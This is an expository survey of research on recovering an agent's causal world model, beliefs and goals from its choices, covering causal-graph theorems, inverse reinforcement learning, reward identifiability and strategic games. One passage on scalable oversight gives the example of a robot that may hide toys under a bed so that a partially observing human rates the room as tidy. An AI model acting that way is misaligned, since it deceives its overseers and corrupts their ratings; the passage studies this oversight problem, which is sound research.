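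For example, suppose demand is fixed at high and the seller can take a bet that pays $1 if it sells more than 90 units and costs $1 if it doesn't. It takes the bet if the price is set at $5, because it expects to sell 100 units, and refuses if the price is set at $8, because it expects to sell 80. Only the price has changed, so the seller must think price affects sales. Similar bets would show whether it thinks price affects complaints.

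It matters that the variables are set from outside. In Schenone's example, an economist called Alex bets on whether Mr Kane earns more than $100,000 a year. Alex might bet that Kane does after learning that Kane chose to go to college, but not after forcing Kane to go, because choosing college is also evidence of ability.

Schenone's theorem has three main axioms. The first rules out causal cycles. The second requires each direct cause to remain informative about its effect, even when the agent knows or sets some of the other causes. The third requires that if neither of two variables causes the other, they are independent once the agent knows the causes of both. If the agent also maximises expected utility and meets a few technical conditions, these axioms hold exactly when a causal graph represents its bets, and that graph is unique. A fourth axiom lets the observer use the agent's ordinary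 conditional beliefs to calculate what it would believe after an intervention.

Schenone recovers a graph and a set of probabilities, whereas Halpern and Piermont recover the structural functions. Schenone also assumes that the model includes every common cause. If the owner's optimism affects both the sales forecast and the price, the model must include it as a variable, even if only as an "unknown factor" that the agent can bet on.

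The agent in the theorem stands for an economist's statistical model, and Schenone presents the axioms as rules that such a model ought to satisfy. They aren't meant to describe how people behave, so whether a shopkeeper would satisfy them is a separate question.

### Changing the data instead

A seller can set its price, but it usually can't set demand or sales. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (Ellis and Thysen, 2022) is therefore about an agent that controls one variable and cares about one outcome. The agent uses a fixed causal graph to predict, from a set of data, what each available action would do. The observer changes the data and records how the agent's choices change.

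Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The drug reduces plaques, a kind of protein deposit in the brain. The doctor also has data on tangles, which are another sign of the disease. The data, which are simulated, cover 80 patients:

| | Patients | Healthy | Share healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plaque, no tangles | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Plaque, no tangles | 10 | 7 | 70% |
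| No plaque, tangles | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Plaque, tangles | 30 | 9 | 30% |

Of the 40 patients without plaque, 20 are healthy, compared with 16 of the 40 with plaque. But patients with plaque are healthy more often than those without it, both among patients with tangles and among patients without tangles. Suppose that patients who take the drug almost never have plaque and that the others almost always do.

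One doctor thinks that treatment affects tangles. Three quarters of the patients without plaque have no tangles, so this doctor predicts that 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 50% of patients will be healthy with the drug. Only a quarter of the patients with plaque have no tangles, so the doctor predicts that 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 40% will be healthy without it. The doctor prescribes the drug because the first figure is higher.

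A second doctor thinks that tangles came before treatment and influenced which patients received it in the past. To this doctor, tangles are a confounder, a common cause that can make treatment look better or worse than it is. Half of all patients have tangles, and the doctor expects the drug to leave that share unchanged. The doctor therefore predicts 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40% with the drug and 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50% without it, and doesn't prescribe it.

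The two doctors' graphs fit any possible data equally well, so neither doctor could learn from data which graph is right. But a drug company that knew a doctor had one of these two graphs could tell which one from a single decision.

### Which parts of the graph the choices reveal

Ellis and Thysen prove that two agents make the same choices from every dataset if and only if they agree on the outcome they want to influence, their preferences over it, the confounders, and the shortest causal chains to the outcome from the action and from each confounder. A chain is shortest if no arrow in the graph skips any of its steps.

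For example, one doctor might think that plaque damages health only directly, and another that it also causes tangles that damage health. Both predict the effect of removing plaque by comparing patients with and without it, and that comparison already includes any effect through tangles. They always make the same choices, so the observer can't tell which of these beliefs a doctor holds.

To find the shortest chains, the observer constructs data in which certain variables are unrelated to the rest. Suppose that whenever plaque is unrelated to everything else, the doctor is equally likely to choose any treatment, even if one treatment goes with much better health. Then every chain in the doctor's graph must pass through plaque.

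A second round of tests reveals the order of the steps. Suppose the doctor's graph is treatment → plaque → tangles → health. If tangles are unrelated to health in the data, the doctor sees no reason to prefer any treatment. If plaque is unrelated to health but the other links remain, the doctor may still prefer one. This difference shows that tangles, rather than plaque, are next to health in the doctor's graph. Ellis and Thysen show that a finite number of carefully constructed datasets is enough when the graph has no confounders, and they extend the approach to graphs with confounders.

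*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), a survey of research on causal beliefs, reports that a later version of the theorem needs only one dataset. However, the observer must know the agent's utility function and assume that how often the agent chooses each option follows the logit formula.

All these results assume that the agent's graph has no colliders. This guarantees that the agent correctly predicts how common each value of each variable is, although it may still be wrong about causes. Ellis and Thysen think their approach would also work for other graphs, with more effort.

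The seller's world model, as drawn so far, violates this assumption because demand and price both affect sales and no arrow connects them. It would satisfy the assumption if the seller recognised that its past prices had followed demand. The graph would then have an arrow from demand to price, and demand would be a confounder.

### When the agent's own choices produce the data

This arrow makes a difference when the seller learns from its own records. Suppose the seller has been following its signal, with the usual errors. It has charged the high price in 69% of high-demand weeks and 31% of low-demand weeks. In the actual market, its records would show:

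| | Average revenue in the records | Average revenue after adjusting for demand |
|---|---|---|
| High price | $378 | $340 |
| Low price | $362 | $400 |

High prices look profitable because the seller tended to charge them in weeks when demand was high. A seller that ignores this would choose the high price, and one that treats demand as a confounder would choose the low price. The shop could learn which kind of seller it faces by watching which price the seller chooses after reviewing the accounts.

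The seller's reaction also changes its later records. If it charged $8 every week apart from occasional slips unrelated to demand, its records would eventually show $340 for the high price and $400 for the low one, and it would discover its mistake. Ellis and Thysen study this kind of feedback and give conditions for testing whether an agent's choices fit their model when the agent's own behaviour generates the data.

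Feedback can also entrench a mistake. In one of their examples, a firm thinks that productivity depends only on education. Education is correlated with productivity among majority workers but not among minority workers. The more majority workers the firm hires, the more valuable education appears in its data, which encourages the firm to keep hiring whichever group is better educated.

### Do people's causal beliefs fit a graph?

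Ambuehl and colleagues argue that researchers can't yet apply these theorems to real people because the methods of Halpern and Piermont and of Schenone require an impractically large number of choices. Suppose the seller's world has just three yes-or-no variables, and the seller can set two of them, price and sales. There are 9 ways to set those two variables or leave them alone, and 8 possible situations in which to do so. The seller would therefore have 9⁸, or about 43 million, conditional actions to rank. An observer who assumed the axioms hold could recover the functions from far fewer choices, but would no longer be testing whether the agent has a causal model.

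Ellis and Thysen's method needs fewer choices, but it assumes that people make no mistakes when they fit their graph to the data. A doctor who believed that tangles were a confounder but got the arithmetic wrong could prescribe the drug anyway, and the drug company would infer the wrong graph. The method also assumes that people maximise expected utility, which experiments generally contradict.

Sandro Ambuehl and Jindi Huang tried a more direct approach in 2025. As the survey describes it, participants spent 100 rounds interacting with a system of three yes-or-no variables and then stated how likely each variable was to take each value, both without intervention and after every possible intervention. Ambuehl and Huang calculated the answers someone would give if they fitted each possible causal graph to the data. They then checked whether each participant's answers matched the predictions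 of one graph or a weighted average of several.

This test can fail, even though three variables allow 25 different graphs without cycles and the answers only have to match some average of the graphs' predictions. The predictions of different graphs overlap a great deal, so most conceivable sets of answers don't match any average of them.

Participants' answers were about three times closer to the best-fitting average of graphs than to a random benchmark. This is some, though not strong, evidence that people's causal beliefs have the structure the theorems assume, because random answers are easy to beat and a substantial part of the variation in the answers remained unexplained.

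The participants also drew graphs of what they thought caused what. Their numerical answers predicted their choices well, but their drawings predicted neither the choices nor the answers. So an observer can't learn which model people use just by asking them to draw it.

Researchers can also disagree about which causal graph a verbal explanation describes. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a study in which people explained in writing why inflation had risen, and two researchers independently turned each explanation into a graph. The two graphs were identical 51% of the time. When one researcher's graph contained an indirect effect, the other's matched it only 21% of the time.

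Ambuehl and Huang (2026), in *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, registered a larger experiment with 1,080 planned participants. It includes situations in which an action has no effect on the outcome, but the order in which the variables appear suggests that it does. Their analysis plan compares each participant's beliefs with two benchmarks stricter than random answers: beliefs shuffled between participants, and the inconsistency that appears when people answer the same question twice.

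The plan also tests implications of a graph. For example, someone who thinks that an action affects the outcome only through a third variable should say that the action has no effect when that variable is held fixed. Even a perfect fit would not always reveal the graphs behind a person's beliefs, because different weighted averages of graphs can produce the same answers.

### How false models survive

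The theorems of Halpern and Piermont and of Ellis and Thysen describe agents whose causal beliefs never change. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study an agent that assigns probability to several causal models, acts on those beliefs and revises them when it sees the results.

Acting on a mistaken causal model can show an agent that the model is wrong. One example is the story of a governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. People began to breed cobras for the money, some escaped, and the number of cobras rose. The governor's model could not explain the increase, so he had to abandon that model.

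Other mistakes last forever because the agent's best action, given its beliefs, never produces evidence against them. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state. In their example, a tribe performs a ritual every morning because it believes the sun would not rise without it. The tribe never misses a day, so its model always makes the right prediction.

The tribe's behaviour shows that it thinks the ritual is worthwhile, but we can't tell from its successful predictions of the sunrise whether it understands the cause. Its misunderstanding would become apparent if it had to predict what would happen on a morning without the ritual. This suggests that an agent needs a more accurate world model to succeed in a wider range of circumstances.

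### Performing well when circumstances change

Richens and Everitt (2024) make this idea precise in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment described by a causal graph and adapts its policy after interventions, possibly random, on one or more variables. They prove that if the agent chooses optimally after every intervention, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility. The result holds for almost all environments that meet certain conditions.

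The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the shop wants to know what probability its rival assigns to high demand before any signal arrives. Roadworks will make demand low with probability r, whatever it would otherwise have been, and the rival knows this.

Suppose a seller's threshold for the high price is 0.3 and it normally gives high demand a probability of 0.5. It will switch to the low price when r reaches 0.4, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the shop sees the switch at 0.4, it can divide 0.3 by 0.6 to recover the seller's normal probability of 0.5.

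An agent's response to a change can also reveal the direction of an arrow in its causal model. A weak signal normally leads the seller to charge the low price. Suppose the seller learns that someone has tampered with this week's signal to make it weak. If it thinks that demand affects the signal, it should ignore the signal, return the probability of high demand to 0.5 and charge the high price. If it thinks that the signal affects demand, perhaps because customers read the forecast and stay away, it should still charge the low price.

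Richens and Everitt show that if the agent falls slightly short of the best possible result, the observer can still recover an approximate model, whose error grows roughly in proportion to the shortfall. In the roadworks example, the difference between the two prices changes by $2 for each percentage point of probability. A seller that might accept an expected loss of up to $5 a week could switch when the probability of high demand is anywhere from 0.275 to 0.325. A switch at r = 0.4 would then mean that its normal estimate is between 0.46 and 0.54. If it might accept a loss of up to $10, the range would be 0.42 to 0.58.

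Ambuehl and colleagues conclude from the theorem that causal models are often necessary for making nearly optimal decisions. The theorem has conditions, however, and the seller shows why they matter:

- Some change in the environment must alter the best decision. After the $3 tax, the high price is better whatever the demand, so a seller could charge it every week without knowing anything about demand.
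- The agent's decision must not affect other variables that in turn affect its utility. A model in which price affects sales and sales affect revenue violates this. The simpler diagram, in which demand and price determine revenue directly, satisfies it.
- The agent must do well after every change in a large family, including changes to each relevant variable. A seller that copes with roadworks may still have no idea what would happen if a competitor closed.

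An observer who sees the agent in only a few of these circumstances cannot uniquely determine its world model. Bellot and colleagues examine what the observer can still predict.

### Achieving many goals

*General agents contain world models* removes the restriction on decisions that affect the environment. It varies the agent's goals instead of the environment. The environment moves between a finite number of states, with probabilities that depend on the agent's actions. A goal can have up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another.

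Suppose the seller lets a program set its prices, and the program can pursue any goal it is given. The seller wants to know the probability p that a quiet week with a low price is followed by a busy week. Let the true value be 0.7.

The shop gives the program a goal with two alternatives. Over the next 100 quiet weeks, it must charge the low price each time, and a busy week must follow either at most k times or more than k times. The program's first move must show which alternative it is aiming for. If k is 50, it should choose "more than 50", and if k is 90, it should choose "at most 90". A perfect program would switch at k = 70, which gives an estimate of 70 ÷ 100 = 0.7. For any value of p, a perfect program's switching point is within 1 of n × p, so the error is less than 1/n.

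For an imperfect agent, let δ be its maximum failure rate, meaning that its probability of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the highest probability possible. The theorem states that the agent's policy determines an estimate of every transition probability p, with:

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If p is 0.7 and the program succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible program, the limits are:

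| Longest goal | Maximum error |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.24 |
| 100 steps | 0.07 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.02 |

The length of the goals matters more than the agent's skill. With goals of 100 steps, an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one would still have a maximum error of 0.09.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. To make next week busy, a program needs to know only which price is more likely to bring in customers, not the probability for each price. It would choose the same price whether the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1. The proof also assumes that the agent can see the state of its environment, that it can eventually get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities don't change. The original seller can't see demand, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

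The recovered model is also less detailed than an SCM. It gives the probability of each next state after each action, but it doesn't show how the variables within a state affect one another, and it can't be used to answer counterfactual questions.

### Accurate models and believed models

Both theorems about competent agents recover the true environment, or something close to it, because an agent with a badly mistaken model would fail at some of the tasks. To apply them to a particular agent, an observer has to establish that it would succeed at all the tasks, including those it has never faced. Good results on a sample of tasks make this more plausible but don't prove it.

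The observer can put the same questions to an agent with a mistaken model, as long as the agent acts consistently on its beliefs. The answers then describe those beliefs instead of the environment. For instance, the roadworks test would work on a seller that was wrong about how likely high demand is.

But the shop would need to know what the seller thinks it can earn, because the threshold of 0.3 comes from the seller's own revenue figures. If the shop used the actual figures, under which the low price always earns more, no belief about demand could explain a price of $8 unless the seller set it by mistake. The shop would then have to consider whether the seller is wrong about its customers or wants something other than revenue.

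## Can an agent's beliefs be separated from its goals?

A seller with mistaken beliefs can set the same prices as one with a different goal. Suppose a second seller knows exactly how its customers behave but seeks profit, and packing each unit costs it $1.50. When weekly demand is high, it expects a profit of $357.50 from the high price and $350 from the low one. When demand is low, it expects $195 from the high price and $210 from the low one. It therefore charges the high price only when demand is high, as does the original seller, which seeks revenue and overestimates how many people will pay $8.

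Choices alone usually can't separate beliefs from goals, however many an observer sees. The observer needs other information about the agent, or an assumption about how it decides. For example, the shop could show both sellers an accurate market survey. The revenue-seeking seller would switch to $5 every week, and the profit-seeking one would carry on as before.

### Two people betting on the weather

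The problem is easiest to see in a simple bet. Someone who maximises expected value bets on rain rather than sun when:

P(rain) × value of winning if it rains > P(sun) × value of winning if it is sunny

Ana thinks the probability of rain is 0.5. She sells ice cream and earns little on wet days, so she values winning a bet at 3 if it rains and 1 if it is sunny. Ben thinks the probability of rain is 0.75 and values winning at 1 in any weather. Multiplying each probability by the value of winning gives 1.5 for rain and 0.5 for sun for Ana, and 0.75 and 0.25 for Ben. The ratio is 3 in both cases, so they make the same bets.

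Changing the stakes doesn't help distinguish the two agents. If each can choose between $10 if it rains and a larger sum if it is sunny, both switch to betting on sun when the larger sum passes $30.

New evidence doesn't help either, if Ana and Ben interpret it in the same way. Suppose a weather app predicts sun three times as often before sunny days as before rainy ones, and today it predicts sun. Ana's odds of rain fall from 1:1 to 1:3, and Ben's from 3:1 to 1:1. Multiplying these odds by the values gives 1 for each, so both are now indifferent between equal bets.

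Observers often measure a belief by comparing a bet with a lottery whose odds everyone knows. Ana and Ben would each swap a bet that pays $10 if it rains for a lottery ticket only if the ticket had more than a 75% chance of winning $10. Ben values $10 equally in any weather, so 75% is the probability he gives to rain. Ana's probability is different because she values $10 less on sunny days, when the lottery could also pay out.

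Ana and Ben would behave differently from each other if a source they both trusted told them that the probability of rain was 0.5. Ana would still favour rain by 3 to 1, and Ben would become indifferent. Telling them the probability is an intervention on the belief itself, like the trade magazine's forecast in the seller example.

### State-dependent utility

Ana has state-dependent utility, meaning that the value of a prize to her depends on which state of the world occurs. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's choices satisfy his axioms, the agent chooses as if maximising expected utility for some utility function and some set of probabilities. But the probabilities are unique only if we assume that each prize has the same utility in every state, which is not true for Ana.

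*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with the example of Mr Smith, a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants to learn from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. If she lives, he will value $x at x. The table shows four ways he might value $x if she dies.

| Value of $x to him if she dies | What his bets suggest |
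|---|---|
| √x, because he becomes more cautious | Which event he finds likelier depends on the size of the prize |
| −x, because he gives up worldly goods | He finds an impossible event likelier than her death |
| The same for every x, because nothing matters to him | He is certain that she will survive |
| x/2, because he enjoys everything less | He gives survival a probability of 2/3 |

The cautious husband and the ascetic one violate Savage's axioms, so an observer could tell that something was wrong. The other two husbands satisfy every axiom but still mislead the observer. In the last row, Mr Smith thinks his wife has an even chance, but when he bets he weighs 0.5 × 1 against 0.5 × 0.5, exactly as if he gave her two chances in three and valued money equally either way.

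More generally, an agent's choices stay the same if we multiply the probability of each state by any positive number, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Using 3 for rain turns Ana's probabilities and utilities into Ben's. Baccelli concludes that even choices that satisfy all of Savage's axioms show only that the agent gives some probability to each event that affects its choices.

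Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds a second ranking, of lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize. Ana might say that she is indifferent between an even chance of "rain and $10" and an even chance of "sun and $30". That would reveal her values, and her bets would then reveal her belief. But nobody can make it rain, so nobody can offer her these lotteries for real, and the observer has to trust what she says she would prefer.

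### Manski's argument

In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argues that the same ambiguity undermines much of applied economics. Economists commonly assume rational expectations, meaning that people know the true probabilities of whatever they are uncertain about, which leaves only their preferences to infer. An economist who made this assumption about the original seller might infer a packing cost of $1.50 that it doesn't have.

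Manski gives the example of deciding whether to go to college. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what a degree would earn them, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings. Manski finds it implausible that students have rational expectations about these earnings, because they face the same problem as labour economists, who have far more data and still disagree about what a degree is worth.

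His other example is a game in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other person refuses. He combines two possible goals, maximising one's own payoff and treating both payoffs equally, with three possible expectations about which offers the other person will accept. Four of the six combinations lead to an even split, so an even split is weak evidence that the proposer cares about fairness.

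### Inverse reinforcement learning

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches an agent's behaviour and infers its reward function, which gives a number for how good each action is for the agent in each state. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, usually giving less weight to later rewards. The central difficulty, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, if the reward is always zero, all behaviour is optimal.

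Economists had been studying almost the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and conclude that, without further restrictions, behaviour can't determine an agent's rewards, its beliefs and how much it discounts the future. One reason is that there are more unknowns than independent probabilities in the agent's policy. With 10 states and 3 actions, a policy contains 20 independent probabilities, but there are 30 rewards to find and another 270 independent numbers in the agent's beliefs about where each action leads.

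Some ambiguity about rewards remains even if the observer knows the agent's beliefs exactly. Let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s, let β be the discount factor, and let h be any function that assigns a number to each state. Then this reward function leads to the same behaviour:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

Computer scientists call this change reward shaping. For example, a commuter might get a reward of 10 for reaching home, with the value of any reward or penalty multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay. Adding a reward of 4.5 for any action that leads to the station, and a penalty of 5 for any action taken there, would not change the commuter's best route. The penalty comes one step after the reward, when it is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the two cancel out.

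The difference matters if circumstances change. Suppose the bus to the station now returns to the office without stopping. A commuter who only wants to get home would no longer take it. A program that had inferred a reward of 4.5 for boarding the bus would ride in circles forever, because doing so is worth 45 in total and getting home is worth at most 10.

Researchers often obtain a single answer by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but give wrong predictions about new circumstances. In the standard model of noisy choice that they use, even the logarithm of the policy fits perfectly as a reward function, though it simply assigns higher rewards to the actions the agent is more likely to take in each state.

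### What different kinds of data leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out exactly how much ambiguity about an agent's reward function several kinds of data leave. They assumed unlimited data and an observer who knows where each action leads.

| Data | What remains unknown about the rewards |
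|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in each state | Everything except which actions are optimal |
| Choices of an agent that makes costly mistakes less often, according to a known formula | Shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of whole sequences of events | Shaping that treats all starting points alike, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
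| Noisy comparisons of sequences of any length | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of sequences of any length | The scale of the rewards, and sometimes more |

Noisy comparisons contain more information than perfect ones. A person who never makes mistakes always chooses the better option, whether it is slightly or much better, so their choices don't show the size of the difference. If mistakes become rarer as the difference grows, a person who chooses one option 95% of the time must think the difference is larger than someone who chooses it 73% of the time does. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends on knowing the exact formula for the mistakes.

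An agent's behaviour also may not show how rewards are divided among an action's possible results. Suppose an action has two equally likely results. Rewards of 5 and 5 lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0 and 10. If conditions change so that the action always has the first result, it is worth 5 in one case and 0 in the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on results, an agent's behaviour in one environment places no limit on the average reward of actions whose effects have changed.

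### Agents that make systematic mistakes

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which covers everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. With a suitable planner, any reward function is compatible with any policy.

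Scientists who face many theories that fit the data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they argue that this doesn't help. Applied to the seller, their method gives these explanations of its prices:

- The seller wants nothing and follows its pricing rule anyway.
- The seller wants only to follow its pricing rule, and does.
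- The seller wants only to break its pricing rule, and always does the opposite of what it wants.

Each of these programs needs to be only slightly longer than the pricing rule. We can also reverse any sensible explanation. A seller that seeks revenue and plans well behaves the same as one that hates revenue and always plans against its own goal. The reversed explanation needs two extra minus signs, and watching the seller in more environments doesn't rule it out, because it fits whatever the seller does there too.

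Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd explanations are close to the simplest possible if the programming language is reasonable. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer. Their reasons are that it would have to specify the size of every human bias, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate human goals from human errors.

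The conjecture is open to doubt. A sensible explanation of human behaviour is surely long, but human behaviour is complicated, and that explanation could still be the shortest way to generate it. The argument for the conjecture might also count against using simplicity in physics. A "law of physics" that merely lists everything that happens need be only slightly longer than the shortest description of those events, yet physicists don't give up on simplicity. These replies are reasonable for the first three explanations, but they don't address the reversed one, which would be almost exactly as simple as the sensible explanation even if the conjecture were false.

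The difference matters for helping the seller get what it wants, but not for predicting its prices in familiar conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a helper needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way of pursuing it.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds a similar problem in the comparisons that people make to train AI systems. It models the log-odds of choosing one option over another as attention × the difference in reward + a default tendency. Suppose someone chooses option A 73% of the time, which is log-odds of about 1. If attention is 1, A's reward might be 1 higher than the other option's, with no default tendency, or 1 lower, with a default tendency of 2 in A's favour. More data would make the 73% estimate more precise but wouldn't help to choose between these explanations.

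### Known rewards

An agent's choices can reveal its beliefs if the observer knows what the agent wants. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues of how professional tennis players choose the direction of each serve. The researchers assumed that winning a game is worth 1 to the server and losing it is worth 0, and they restricted the form that the servers' beliefs could take. Under these assumptions, they could identify from the servers' choices how each player thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning.

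The assumption is plausible because professionals want to win whatever the score. It would be less plausible for Ana, whose income depends on the event she is betting on.

Tasks with known rewards can also show how people make mistakes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that used such tasks to estimate how randomly people choose and what they think their actions will do. An observer could then use those estimates to infer unknown goals in other tasks, but only if people make the same kinds of mistakes in those tasks.

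### Environments with different dynamics

The commuter's response to the new bus route would show whether boarding the bus was rewarding in itself. More generally, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an agent's behaviour in two environments determines its rewards up to a constant, if the rewards are the same in both and actions have sufficiently different effects. Observing the agent with two different discount factors also works.

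The theorem requires that the agent choose with a known kind of randomness and that the observer know what the agent expects its actions to do in each environment. If the commuter keeps taking the bus because they haven't heard about the new route, the observer could wrongly conclude that they enjoy the ride.

Behaviour in one environment is sometimes enough to identify an agent's reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers rewards that depend only on the state. Behaviour determines these up to a constant unless the states can be given scores, not all equal, such that in every state the expected score of the next state is the same whichever action the agent takes.

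### Asking about beliefs

Manski recommends asking people for their probabilities and combining the answers with their choices. Since the early 1990s, surveys have asked people for their chances of losing their job, being a victim of crime or earning a certain income. If Ana reports a 50% chance of rain, her bets show that she values winning three times as much when it rains as when it doesn't.

Asking agents what they believe doesn't always separate their beliefs from their goals, even when their answers are accurate. In Manski's game of dividing money, suppose the proposers also report how likely they think each offer is to succeed. Under two of his three expectations, selfish and fair-minded proposers make different offers, so the observer can tell them apart. Under the third, the chance of success rises from zero to certainty as the offer approaches half, and both kinds of proposer offer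 half.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies what remains unknown when an observer has a complete model of someone's beliefs. The person judges an AI system after seeing only part of what it did. Suppose the person sees a tidy room and thinks it equally likely that a robot put the toys away or hid them under the bed. Their rating then reflects the average value of the two outcomes, and the observer can't tell from that rating alone how much the person dislikes hidden toys.

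### An assumed form of error

Observers can also assume a formula for how the agent makes mistakes. The usual choice is softmax, in which the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their expected utilities multiplied by a sensitivity, α. An agent with α = 0 chooses at random, and an agent with a very high α almost always chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

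In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) tested how much this assumption helps with realistic amounts of data. In 50 simulations of agents making uncertain choices, the 90% interval for α contained the true value 45 times, as expected. The estimates of beliefs and utilities were much less precise, because a change in one could compensate for a change in the other.

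Helzner then added choices between lotteries with known probabilities. Beliefs don't affect these choices, so with unlimited data they would identify the utilities. But with the total number of choices unchanged, including them narrowed the intervals for the utilities by less than 1%. A proof of identifiability is therefore a poor guide to how much an observer can learn from an ordinary dataset.

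Helzner also applied the method to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model prioritised insurance claims and chose between gambles on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Helzner varied the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, and detected an effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. The method can measure how closely a model's choices follow expected utility even when its beliefs and goals remain uncertain, but only if softmax describes the model's errors.

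### Predictions that don't depend on the difference

Some predictions are the same for every combination of beliefs and goals that fits the data. Rawat and Rust report that economists have found important classes of such predictions, and Bellot and colleagues look for actions that an agent would take under every world model consistent with its behaviour. For example, under the $3 tax, the revenue-seeking seller and the profit-seeking seller would both charge the high price whatever the demand, so the shop can predict the seller's response without knowing which one it faces.

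## What can play in a game reveal about a player's beliefs and payoffs?

So far, the seller's choices have depended on its goals and its beliefs about customers. When an agent plays against other agents, its choices also depend on what it expects them to do, and those expectations are hidden too.

Most studies of games simplify the problem by assuming an equilibrium, in which every player does as well as it can given how the others behave. They therefore assume that the players predict one another correctly, at least on average.

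Even under that assumption, play often only partially identifies the players' payoffs. Without the assumption, an observer can still learn something about a player's beliefs, but usually needs a variable that affects a rival's payoff and not the player's own.

### Two reasons to refuse a low offer

Economists call Manski's game of dividing money the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a pot, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. A responder that cared only about the money it got from the game would accept any positive offer, but people often refuse unfair ones.

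Clifton (2021), in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, considers two reasons the responder might refuse a low offer. It may dislike unfair treatment, or it may hope that a reputation for refusing low offers will bring better ones later. In Clifton's model, an offer below 0.4 of the pot is unfair. Accepting an unfair offer s is worth s − F to the responder, where F measures its dislike of unfairness. Refusing is worth I, the future gain it expects. It therefore accepts an unfair offer only if s is greater than F + I.

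Suppose the proposer considers two models of the responder:

- **Fairness model:** F = 0.15 and I = 0.05.
- **Reputation model:** F = 0.05 and I = 0.15.

Under both models, the responder refuses offers below 0.2 and accepts those above 0.2. Any record of past play is equally likely under either model, so Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities of the two models unchanged. A proposer that starts out 90% sure of the reputation model will still be 90% sure after a million rounds.

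Now suppose that the two play once, and both know that there will be no later rounds. The hope of future gain disappears, and the responder accepts any offer above F. The table shows the proposer's options if it is 90% sure of the reputation model:

| Offer | Fairness model | Reputation model | Proposer's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0.05 | Refuses | Accepts | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 |
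| Just above 0.15 | Accepts | Accepts | 0.85 |
| Just above 0.2 | Accepts | Accepts | 0.8 |

The lowest offer has the highest expected value whenever the probability of the reputation model exceeds 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.895. If the fairness model is true, the responder refuses this offer and both players get nothing.

Clifton's example shows how a mistaken prior can cause a damaging conflict that no amount of data from the same setting would prevent. A cautious proposer could instead offer just above 0.2. This offer would succeed however the total of 0.2 divides between F and I, provided that neither is negative, and would leave the proposer with only 0.05 less of the pot than the best safe offer in the table.

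Data from anonymous, one-off games would settle the question, because they would show the proposer whether the responder starts accepting offers at 0.05 or at 0.15. Laboratory experiments on the ultimatum game are anonymous for this reason.

### Reasoning about other players' reasoning

In the reputation model, the responder itself models other players, expecting future proposers to notice its refusals and raise their offers. Clifton points out that nesting models in this way increases the number of explanations an observer has to consider.

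Aguirregabiria (2020), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, describes two common ways to model players' beliefs about one another. In a level-k model, a level-0 player has arbitrary beliefs, a level-1 player thinks everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 player thinks everyone else is at level 1, and so on. In a cognitive hierarchy model, each player thinks the others are a mixture of all the levels below its own.

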